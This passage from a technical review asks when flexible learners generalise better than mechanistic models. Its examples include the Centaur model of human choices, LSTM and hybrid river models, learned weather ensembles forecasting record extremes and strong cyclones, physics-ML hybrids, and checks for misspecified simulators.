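The most ambitious challenge to specialised theories is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of psychology experiments. The transcripts cover 160 experiments, more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's choices so far. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants held back from training more accurately than cognitive models designed for that task did.

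Those participants faced tasks that were in the training data. In Wu's comparison, this is the situation in which flexible learners keep up with theories anyway, so Binz and colleagues' tests on altered tasks are more relevant here. They made three kinds of change:

- **A new story.** In the "two-step" task, people choose between two spaceships that usually fly to different planets, and then look for treasure where they land. The altered version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.
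- **A new structure.** The training data included games with two options to explore, and the test had three.
- **A new subject.** The test used logical reasoning problems, which were absent from the training data.

Centaur predicted people better than the original language model in all three. This is evidence for the rival claim, because nobody wrote a theory of these tasks into Centaur. It learned from a very broad collection of experiments, in addition to Llama's training text.

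Centaur's accuracy is still moderate in absolute terms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives its average negative log-likelihood on the two-step task as 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 60% for the choice the person actually made, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. The paper also reports that when Centaur played the game by itself, its simulated players, like the human ones, ranged from those who planned ahead to those who mostly repeated whatever had just earned a reward.

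Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts people's choices largely from habits that show up in their earlier choices, which are included in the transcript. If someone has picked the left-hand option nine times in a row, a model can do well on the tenth choice without using any information about the task. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) by replacing the instructions with an order to give one particular answer every time. Centaur often continued to predict what the human participants had chosen instead of giving that answer.

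This weakens the evidence from the magic carpets, because a predictor that ignores the story would do just as well when the story changes. The results from the three-option games and the reasoning problems are harder to explain this way, although habits could help with the games too. Also, Centaur was trained to predict people, not to follow instructions, and habits are part of human behaviour. Relying on habits harms transfer only if people's habits differ in the new setting.

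*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects instead that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought. It describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition that could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. The paper considers the reply that predicting behaviour without mechanisms is an achievement in itself, but maintains that this cannot lead to a unified theory of the mind. That may be right, but it doesn't directly address whether Centaur's predictions transfer.

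Wu suggests judging language models that stand in for human subjects by the same kind of transfer error as the lottery models. For Centaur, this would mean repeatedly leaving whole families of experiments out of its training and comparing its errors on them with those of theories fitted to the same remaining data. Three altered tasks are too few to show how large Centaur's worst failures are, and in the lottery experiments the theories differed from the flexible learners in their worst failures.

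## When do learners beat physical models of rivers and weather?

Learners beat physical models of rivers and weather when their training data include conditions like the ones they have to predict. A network trained on hundreds of river basins can forecast flow in a basin outside its training data better than a physical model fitted to that basin's own records, and learned weather models now outperform physical ones on most standard scores. Learners can lose this advantage when a whole region is missing from the training data, and in one experiment a weather model trained without any severe tropical cyclones could not forecast one.

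### A river as a set of stores

A river basin is the land that drains past one point on a river. A *conceptual river model* treats it as a few stores of water, such as snow, soil and groundwater, with rules for how much moves between them each day. In HBV, a simple model of this kind, the share of rain that gets through the soil to the groundwater is

$$\left(\frac{\text{water in the soil}}{\text{most the soil can hold}}\right)^{\beta},$$

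and the groundwater releases a fixed fraction k of its contents to the river each day. Suppose the soil holds 100 mm of a possible 200 mm, β is 2 and 20 mm of rain falls. A quarter of the rain, 5 mm, gets through. If that brings the groundwater to 50 mm and k is 0.1, the river receives 5 mm that day and, if no more rain falls, 4.5 mm the next.

The modeller calibrates β, k and the other parameters by adjusting them until the simulated flow matches the flow recorded at a gauge. The equations apply to any basin, but the parameter values differ between basins because, for example, sandy soil drains faster than clay. Only a few per cent of the world's basins have gauges, so for most rivers the modeller has no flow record to calibrate against.

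The usual flexible learner for this task is a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM). It reads the weather day by day, along with fixed features of the basin such as its area and soil type, and stores what it needs to remember in numbers called memory cells. Each cell c changes according to

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,$$

where g is new information, f sets how much of its old content the cell keeps, and i sets how much of the new information it takes in. The network computes all three from the day's inputs and its own previous output, and a last layer turns the cells into a predicted flow. A groundwater store that loses 10% of its water a day corresponds to f = 0.9. But the LSTM has to learn from data that a cell should behave like this, and nothing forces it to conserve water.

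### Predicting rivers without gauges

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, trained LSTMs on about 30 years of daily records from 531 American basins. They split the basins into groups and predicted each group with networks trained only on the others. According to Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, LSTMs tested this way are more accurate than established physical models calibrated on the test basins' own records.

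A related paper led by Kratzert (2019) helps explain this. Conventional river models get much worse when calibrated on many basins at once rather than one at a time, whereas a single LSTM trained on all 531 basins outperformed several of these models. A shared value of k has to be a compromise between sand and clay, but the LSTM takes each basin's features as inputs, so it can learn how drainage varies with soil.

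The network can learn the effects of area and soil only from a varied set of basins, because neither changes in the records of a single basin. The 531 basins range from 4 to 2,000 km² and from very wet to very dry, so a new basin of 300 km² with a moderate climate falls within the range of the training data. Recording the soil turns a mechanism shift between basins into a covariate shift, as recording the closeness of friendships did for contagion. Varied training data can therefore replace an equation's assumptions if the recorded features include the ones that matter.

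A later LSTM applies the same idea to floods worldwide and now supplies public forecasts in over 80 countries. Its developers used data from 5,680 gauges and tested it only on gauges and years left out of training. They compared it with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood model, using a score that counts both missed floods and false alarms. For floods of a size that occurs about once in two years, the LSTM did better at 70% of gauges. For once-in-ten-years floods, which are rarer in the training data, it did better at 49%, equally well at 27% and worse at 24%.

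GloFAS had an advantage in the comparison because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges. But the LSTM used extra rainfall data, some of it from satellites, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of learning. Neither system is very reliable yet. For once-in-five-years floods, average scores by continent ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 for the LSTM and from 0.15 to 0.32 for GloFAS, where 1 is perfect.

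### When a whole region has no data

Choosing test basins at random makes the task easier, because nearly every test basin has training basins close by. Feng and colleagues call this interpolation. To test extrapolation, they divided the United States into seven regions, trained on six and predicted the seventh.

They compared an LSTM with a *differentiable river model*, a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV from a basin's features and past weather, and HBV's equations then calculate the flow. "Differentiable" means that a computer can trace how a small change in any parameter would alter the error in the predicted flow. The LSTM can therefore learn to set good parameters from flow records alone, without being given the right value of k. Because it only sets parameters, it can change how fast the groundwater drains but can't create water.

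Feng and colleagues measured accuracy partly by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is the R² of the predicted flows. In earlier work on basins in the training data, the hybrid had a median of 0.71 and the LSTM 0.72. For randomly chosen new basins, the hybrid came close to the LSTM or beat it, depending on the weather records used. For whole new regions, Feng and colleagues found the hybrid more accurate, and clearly better at predicting how average and high flows changed over the years.

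Built-in equations therefore helped most where the data were sparsest. But the hybrid had also learned from hundreds of basins how soil and climate relate to HBV's parameters, so its success isn't evidence that a conventionally calibrated model would do as well. Feng and colleagues note that nobody had systematically tested conventional models on whole regions without gauges. In later tests across continents, differentiable models again generalised better than an LSTM, but HBV's simplified structure put them at a disadvantage in cold or very dry regions and in basins that people have heavily altered.

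### Rivers in a warmer climate

Even in a basin with a gauge, warming can create conditions that the records don't cover. Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, trained an LSTM on 15 basins in California and compared its response to warming with that of three physical models. Warmer air can evaporate more water, so if rainfall stays the same, less water should reach the river over a year. But under strong warming, the LSTM could predict misleading increases in annual flow.

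Training the LSTM on the physical models' output as well as real records made its projections more reliable in some cases. An LSTM trained on more than 500 basins also responded more realistically. This supports the idea that varied data can replace assumptions, perhaps because hot basins elsewhere resemble a warmer California. The resemblance is imperfect, though, because the plants and soils of a hot basin have had a long time to adapt to the heat.

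No one can yet check these projections against river flows in a warmer climate, so "realistic" here means consistent with physical reasoning. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, revisited the problem using three deep-learning and three physical models. They raised the temperature and the amount of water the air could evaporate, and argued for building physical constraints into the learners.

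### Learned weather models in 2026

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned weather model takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Their forecasts usually start from an estimate of the current weather that is also produced with a physical model, so they still depend on physical models for their data.

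Both kinds of model can produce an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the physical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average error was 25% smaller than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 17% smaller. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's error by 14%.

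Learned models don't lead on every measure. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles on the same year. In two-day forecasts of wind speed, two of the four had errors about 19% larger than the physical ensemble's, although all four were better for temperature.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

Average scores can hide a failure on rare events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong cyclones from the training data of a model called FourCastNet. They left out every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly the storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model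 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

Removing a quarter of the training data could have hurt the model by itself, so the researchers trained a control version with the same amount removed at random but every strong storm kept. They trained five networks on each dataset and started each network from 51 slightly different estimates of the weather, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per dataset.

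The control version did about as well as the version trained on all the data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from both versions fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms never forecast a pressure below 980 hPa for Lee. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

The restricted version performed about as well as the others on ordinary weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the 20 strong storms, so a forecaster who looked only at the usual scores would have had no warning of the failure. The versions differed only in their training data, which makes this unusually clear evidence that missing examples caused the failure. But the evidence covers only one model and one kind of weather, and FourCastNet is older than the ensembles now in use.

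### Do learned models fail on record heat?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same problem in real forecasts. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

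Zhang and colleagues compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physical model. GraphCast and FuXi forecast ordinary temperatures better than HRES, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models' forecasts of record heat were too cool, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the temperature broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected ensembles trained on the same historical data to share it.

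Two replies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Each of the three learned models gives a single forecast and is trained to predict the average of all likely outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed around 35 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The best forecast of the average is 35 °C. Days hotter than 38 °C average 38.9 °C, so on those days the forecast is 3.9 °C too low on average. On days hotter than 40 °C, it is 5.6 °C too low on average. The error grows as the record rises, even though the forecast uses the exact probabilities.

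HRES simulates one possible course of the weather rather than predicting an average, so its forecasts can be as extreme as the real weather. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records, HRES also had a much smaller error than the mean of ECMWF's physical ensemble. If having a larger error than HRES on records showed that the learned models extrapolate poorly, it would show the same about the physical ensemble.

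Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and repeated the test on cases where both models forecast a record. HRES still performed better. These checks reduce the bias from selecting events by their outcome, but they still compare an average with a single possible outcome.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the forecasts against different reference data, using ERA5 for the learned models and ECMWF's operational analysis for HRES. This is common practice, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison with the same reference for every model. When they used ERA5 both to identify record temperatures and to measure errors, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on those records two days ahead. When they measured errors against the operational analysis, HRES was best. HRES predicted the strength of record winds better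 with either reference, so that part of the original finding is more secure.

### Ensembles beyond the record

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem with averages, because each ensemble gives a probability for a record. The table shows Wessel and colleagues' results for record heat in 2022. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities. The scores and frequencies are for forecasts three days ahead, and the missed records are for forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

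| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records hotter than every forecast | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physical | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physical ensemble forecast too few records and the corrected ensemble forecast too many, while the learned ensembles were close to the right number. But these results compare the forecasts with the operational analysis, which the two learned models had trained on. Against ERA5, their advantage mostly shrank, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The learned models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with improvements of 7% and 10% at three days.

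Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the archived 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021, so some of these "records" may have had precedents in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2021, which rules out such precedents for the same place and month.

They also tested thresholds above the old record, set in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes. With ERA5 as the reference, all four learned ensembles beat the physical one at the old heat record two days ahead, with errors 18% to 34% smaller. At two standard deviations above the record, their errors were 55% to 62% smaller. This larger gain is weak evidence that the learned ensembles extrapolate well, because only 28 observations were that extreme. Most of the gain came from times when no such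 heat occurred, because the physical ensemble forecast it about eight times too often. On the 28 observations, three of the four learned ensembles did worse than the physical one.

The results for cold are better evidence because they include 203 observations at the same distance beyond the record. All four learned ensembles forecast these better than the physical ensemble did two days ahead. For wind, one learned ensemble was worse than the physical one throughout, and two others were no longer better than it at the most extreme thresholds ten days ahead.

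### What counts as unfamiliar weather?

The results of the tests on records and the cyclone experiment can both be right, because the events they tested were new in different senses. When a town reaches 38 °C for the first time, the training data of a global model may already include many similar days elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point about their own results. Similar events elsewhere may also explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a sign that models can generalise from similar extremes in other regions. In the cyclone experiment, the training data contained no severe tropical storms from any region.

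Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation by removing strong cyclones from the training data for one ocean at a time. One model was trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific, but with those from the Atlantic and elsewhere. It forecast that the Pacific storms would intensify, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as a model trained on all the data. Models trained without one ocean's strong storms were generally less accurate than the full model, but much better than the one trained without any strong tropical cyclones.

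The most restricted version was trained on many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but they didn't help it with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

The experiment also suggests that a model can forecast fairly well while violating a physical law. In a real cyclone, the forces on the air above the surface layer nearly balance, which ties the wind speed to the pressure. Near the storm's centre, FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance about equally whether or not its training data included strong storms. The full version still forecast strong storms fairly well. The researchers infer that enforcing the balance might not have fixed the restricted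 version's forecasts, because it lacked examples of strong storms.

A learned model can predict a storm's path well but its strength poorly, because the path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common in any training set, while extreme strength is rare. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But FGN's peak winds were too weak, and the physical ensemble's were closer to the operational analysis. Part of the reason may be that the ERA5 training data underestimate these winds.

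*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than numerical models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

If the problem is missing examples, simulations could supply more. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding record-breaking events from physical simulations to the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also consider physically simulated storms more promising than storms generated by another learned model, which might have the same gaps. They caution that nobody yet knows how to insert physically simulated storms into realistic global weather without making the forecasts worse.

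## What happens when the built-in assumptions are wrong?

When a model's assumptions are wrong, more data can narrow the estimated uncertainty around a wrong answer. The fitted parameters shift to compensate for whatever the equations leave out, so the model may still predict well in the conditions it was fitted to and then fail elsewhere. Adding a learned component can correct the error within the range of the training data. Outside that range, the correction works only if the missing process behaves as the learned component predicts.

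### More data, same error

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, uses the example of a machine that turns effort x into work y. The modeller assumes a straight line, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. In reality, friction takes a growing share of the effort, and the true curve is

$$y=\frac{0.65x}{1+0.05x}.$$

This is close to a line with a slope of 0.65 for small efforts, but it gradually flattens and never reaches 13. The table shows the slopes that O'Hagan estimated from noisy measurements, with standard errors in parentheses.

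| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 11 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the true efficiency is three standard errors from the estimate. With 91 measurements, it is more than six standard errors away, because the extra data shrink the standard error without bringing the estimate closer to the true value. Wrongly assuming that evidence is independent can also lead to unjustified confidence, as it did in the source-detection methods that counted the same evidence several times.

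At an effort of 20, the line fitted to efforts between 0.1 and 4 predicts 11.3 units of work, but the machine does only 6.5. Putting the true efficiency into the same equation gives an even worse prediction, 13. The fitted slope is wrong as a measure of efficiency partly because it includes some of the effect of friction, which also makes it predict slightly better than the true efficiency does.

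*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) cites the general result that, as data accumulate, standard Bayesian methods settle on the parameter values that bring the model closest to the true distribution of the data, a "wrong-yet-interpretable" estimate. For the machine, these values give the line with the smallest average squared error over the efforts that were measured. The best slope therefore differs between the table's columns, although the machine is the same. If the model were correct, a covariate shift would not change the best parameter values.

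The error can also bias more than one parameter. In *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022), researchers simulated blood pressure with one model, then fitted the results with a simpler model that left out one source of resistance. The larger the missing resistance, the more biased their estimate of the remaining resistance was, and the more they overestimated the measurement noise.

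### Three places to put a learned part

If modellers know that their equations are incomplete, they can add a learned part in one of three places.

| What the network learns | How the model makes a prediction |
|---|---|
| The residual | The equations give a prediction and the network adds a correction |
| The parameters | The network sets the parameters for each case and the equations give the prediction |
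| A missing term | The network supplies one term of a differential equation, which a computer then solves |

Learning the parameters, as the river hybrids did, preserves the most structure. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) gives the example of a bioreactor model in which a network predicts how fast cells grow and fixed equations track the material. The equations conserve mass whatever growth rate the network predicts. However, the model can't represent anything its equations rule out. In a simple contagion model, no value of β produces a case when nobody is infected, so a network that only sets β can't account for a traveller who brings the disease in.

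A learned missing term could represent such arrivals. It can also be kept when the starting conditions or other parameters change, provided the network has learned the missing process and not an error in another term. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that researchers can later examine the learned term and try to replace it with an explicit formula.

Learning the residual preserves the least, because nothing keeps the corrected prediction physically possible and the network has learned the errors that the equations made under the old conditions.

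The best correction still depends on why the equations are wrong. Suppose an epidemic model predicts 100 cases in a town, but the local clinic records 80. A residual correction subtracts 20, while a learned parameter might set the share of cases that reach the clinic at 80%. Both fit this town's total equally well, but in a larger town where the equations predict 400 cases, the residual correction gives 380 and the learned parameter gives 320. The second figure is right if a fifth of patients never see a doctor, and the first is right if 20 patients in each town see a company doctor instead of going to the clinic.

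### When the learned part takes over

O'Hagan also modeled the machine as y = βx + δ(x), where the learned residual δ is a flexible curve. For any value of β, some δ makes the sum match the data perfectly. If β = 0, for instance, δ describes all of the machine's output. The data alone therefore can't determine how much of the output to attribute to each term.

Predictions within the range of the data were good and improved with more measurements. Beyond that range, there are no data to estimate δ, so the predictions return to the fitted line. The estimate of β became much more uncertain, which is more realistic, but it still missed 0.65. O'Hagan suggests adding knowledge about the missing part, for example that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises. Extrapolation also requires knowing how friction behaves beyond the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

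When a model combines physical equations with a neural network, the network can fit the data with little help from the equations. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) shows that this can be hard to notice from prediction errors alone. One test used measurements from a real wind tunnel, where a rough physical model with one unknown parameter fed into a neural network that predicted air pressure. After ordinary training, the prediction error was 53.1 and the parameter was off by 0.70 from a published reference value. Takeishi's training method lowered the prediction error only slightly, to 50.9, but lowered the parameter's error to 0.02.

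Takeishi's method favours solutions in which small changes to the network's weights barely affect the error. The reasoning is that a network needs finely tuned weights to make up for a badly wrong parameter. Takeishi cautions that the method can't guarantee finding the correct parameter, and that a model with the correct parameter may not generalise best.

The order of the physical model and the network also matters. *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025) notes that a network applied to the physical model's output can override that model, whereas a physical model applied to the network's output can't be ignored.

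Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, tested whether keeping the two parts separate helps under new conditions. They simulated a pendulum with three forces that their list of candidate equation terms could not express exactly. During training, they penalised the network for overlapping with any term on the list, so it would learn only what the equations couldn't express. They compared this with a hybrid that only kept the network's contribution small.

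Under shifted conditions, the penalty reduced the error in the predicted rates of change by a factor of about 400. But within the training range, it increased the error in the pendulum's predicted path about twelvefold. On another test outside the range, all the methods predicted the path about equally badly. The penalty helped most when the list of terms captured part of the dynamics, and less when the list was nearly complete or badly inadequate.

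### Pendulums and anaesthetic doses

*Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (Meir, Linial and colleagues, 2026) compares a physical model, a neural network and a hybrid of the two in two simulated systems. The hybrid learns terms missing from the physical model, with one correction for how the system moves by itself and another for how it responds to an intervention. To stop the networks from overriding the physics, the researchers held the physical part fixed when they trained the corrections.

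In one experiment, the system was a heavy cylinder swinging from one end, while the physical model assumed a pendulum with all its mass at one point. During training, a constant torque of 10 to 12 units acted on the cylinder. With new cylinders and torques in the same range, the physical model did worst, and the hybrid did slightly better than the network. With torques of 12.5 to 13.5, all three got worse and the hybrid did best. In another test, the torque changed partway through the swing to between 6 and 11. The hybrid again held up better than the network as the torque moved further from the training range.

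The physical model's equation can describe the cylinder exactly, although Meir and colleagues attribute the model's poor result to incomplete physics. A typical cylinder in the experiment, with a mass of 3.75 kg and a length of 4.25 m, moves just like a point mass of 2.3 kg on an arm of 3.4 m. The error must therefore come from the mass and length estimates, which a separate network produced after training on simulated point-mass pendulums. The experiment shows that a hybrid can correct badly estimated parameters, but it provides little evidence about whether a hybrid can compensate for missing physics.

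The other experiment is a better test of wrong equations. The task was to choose a dose of the anaesthetic propofol that would bring its concentration in the brain to a target. The physical model used formulas based on 24 adults to calculate how fast the drug moves around a patient's body. The experiment treated a later model, based on about 1,000 people, as the truth. The ages, weights and heights came from 12,155 real hospital patients, but the doses and responses were simulated.

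The researchers trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less. For similar patients, the neural network chose the best doses and the physical model the worst. For patients who were older or heavier, but not both, the hybrid did best. For those who were both, the hybrid again did best and the neural network did worst.

Meir and colleagues conclude from building these models that hybrids are most useful when the equations are relevant but incomplete. If the equations need massive corrections, a purely learned model may do better, and if they are already accurate, a learned part may just add noise.

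### Carbon uptake in forests

*Process-Informed Neural Networks* (Wesselkamp, Moser and colleagues, 2024) tested how well five hybrid designs predict the carbon that trees take up each day through photosynthesis, using real measurements from five European forests. It compared the hybrids with an ordinary neural network and with PRELES, an established forest model whose parameters were fitted to the same data.

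For a new year in a familiar forest, the hybrid that learned the residual worked best and was the only one to beat the ordinary network. For a new forest in a year covered by the training data, the best design fed PRELES's output into a network that corrected its bias. For a new forest in a new year, the best design used one network to set PRELES's parameters and another to correct its output. That design did about as well with one day of data per week as with all seven, while PRELES and the ordinary network did clearly worse with less data.

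Adding structure therefore helped more as the test conditions moved further from the training data. But the differences in the last test were small, and the error bars overlapped. The new forest was always Hyytiälä in Finland, where scientists originally developed PRELES. The PRELES equations may suit that forest unusually well, which would give every design that uses them an advantage.

Wesselkamp and colleagues also simulated predators and prey, and fitted models to only nine observations. The hybrid beat the neural network in every version of the test. A purely mechanistic model beat both, even when its formula for how predators feed was slightly wrong.

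### Machine maintenance and fair comparisons

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that add physical knowledge to learned models for detecting faults in machines or predicting when they will fail. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional models made, but the evidence that these models generalise is weaker. Most studies that claimed generalisation tested models on conditions that were left out of the training data but fell within the range it covered. Braun and colleagues found almost no tests under genuinely new conditions.

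They also found that the source of an improvement was often unclear. Many models learn partly from simulated data, and some contain no physical equations once trained. Suppose a plain network learns from measurements of a bearing at 1,000 to 2,000 revolutions per minute, while a physics-informed one also learns from simulations at up to 3,000. If the second does better at 2,500, the extra data may fully explain the difference. The pendulum experiment by Meir and colleagues has a similar weakness, because a network trained on simulations assisted the hybrid but not the purely learned model.

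A fair comparison would test the plain network and the hybrid, each with and without the simulated data. If the plain network matches the hybrid once it has the simulated data, the benefit came from the data. If the hybrid still performs better, its structure probably helped. The networks should also be the same size and be tuned equally, much as Stańczak and Niazi propose for cell biology. Only a minority of the reviewed studies compared a model with an otherwise identical one without the physics.

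The test data also must not be used to fit the equations built into a model. In one study that Braun and colleagues criticise, researchers fitted the parameters of two laws of metal fatigue to the whole dataset before setting part of it aside for testing. Their physics-informed model therefore had information from the test cases that a purely learned model lacked.

### Checking a model against its own data

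The simplest check is to look for a pattern in a model's errors. When the errors left after fitting vary smoothly with the conditions, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a term for the missing part. For O'Hagan's machine, the best straight line fitted to efforts up to 4 is about 0.05 too low at efforts of 1 and 2, and 0.09 too high at 4. But the standard errors in the table imply that single measurements vary by about 0.25, so detecting the bend takes many measurements.

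Fitting the model separately to different parts of the data can reveal more. With 91 measurements in each range, the slope is 0.611 for efforts up to 2 and 0.528 for efforts from 2 to 6. A gap this large, nearly four standard errors, would be very unlikely if the true relationship were a straight line. Neither check can detect a bend that begins beyond the last measurement.

### When reality lies outside the simulator

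Researchers often estimate a model's parameters by drawing many parameter values, simulating data from each, and training a neural network to infer the parameters from the data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) found that such networks gave essentially the same answers as standard Bayesian sampling when the simulator was right, but considerably different ones when it was wrong.

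Suppose a network learns from simulations of y = βx, where x is effort, β is between 0.3 and 0.8, and there is almost no noise. It gets two measurements, at efforts of 1 and 20. In the simulations, it can estimate β almost equally well by dividing either measurement by its effort or by averaging the two results. The real machine produces 0.62 and 6.5, which imply slopes of 0.62 and 0.325. Fitting the line by least squares gives 0.326. The network might return 0.326, 0.62 or something in between, depending on which method it learned.

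The standard method's estimate is also wrong, but its meaning is clear. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that a network's answer may instead reflect its training simulations and design. The answer can also be confidently wrong. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a network that estimates the parameters of a storm-surge model. After a rare Category 5 storm, the network might confidently return parameters that underestimate the surge's peak.

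*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes a basic safeguard called the *prior predictive check*. Before relying on the network, researchers simulate data from many parameter values and check whether the real data fall within the simulated range. They need to check combinations of measurements as well as single values. In the example, 0.62 and 6.5 are each within the simulated range, but the second measurement is only 10.5 times the first, while in the simulations it is always about 20 times the first. For complex data, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* has the network compress each dataset into a few numbers, then measures how far the real data's numbers are from the simulated ones.

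This check can't reveal every mistake. On Twitter, for instance, a complex adoption with a posting delay can look just like an ordinary simple one, so it can fall within the simulated range and still get the wrong label.

Detecting a mismatch also doesn't show how to correct it. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) groups the remedies into three kinds: removing the features of the data that the simulator reproduces incorrectly, changing the update rule so that mismatched data have less influence, and modelling the error explicitly. For the machine, dropping the measurement at 20 would give an estimate of 0.62, close to the true efficiency. Dropping the measurement at 1 instead would also remove the conflict, but would give 0.325. Choosing correctly requires knowing that friction matters less at low effort, which can't be learned from the simulator or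 the two measurements.

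## Is it interpretability itself that improves generalisation?

There is little evidence that interpretability itself improves generalisation. When a readable model copes better with new conditions than a flexible learner does, another property, such as a correct formula or a well-chosen input, can usually explain the result. In comparisons inside language models, readable features have mostly done worse under shift than unreadable ones. Being able to read a model does help when somebody notices a fault in it and fixes it.

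### Four explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | Why it might help | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | A model with little freedom can fit fewer coincidences | Restrict a flexible learner without making it more readable or more correct |
| Correct structure | The right formula still holds beyond the training data | Replace the formula with a wrong one of the same size |
| Features that keep their meaning | An input that means the same thing everywhere supports the same rule everywhere | Give the same input to a flexible learner |
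| Human repair | Somebody sees a fault and removes it | Compare the model before and after the repair, and train an unreadable model on the repaired data |

Low capacity, correct structure and stable features can all help a model generalise, even if nobody can read it. The contagion classifier based on adoption order was small and readable but still transferred badly. Repairing faults is the only explanation that depends on people seeing how a model works, and even then another tool might reveal the same fault.

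### Straight lines with one input

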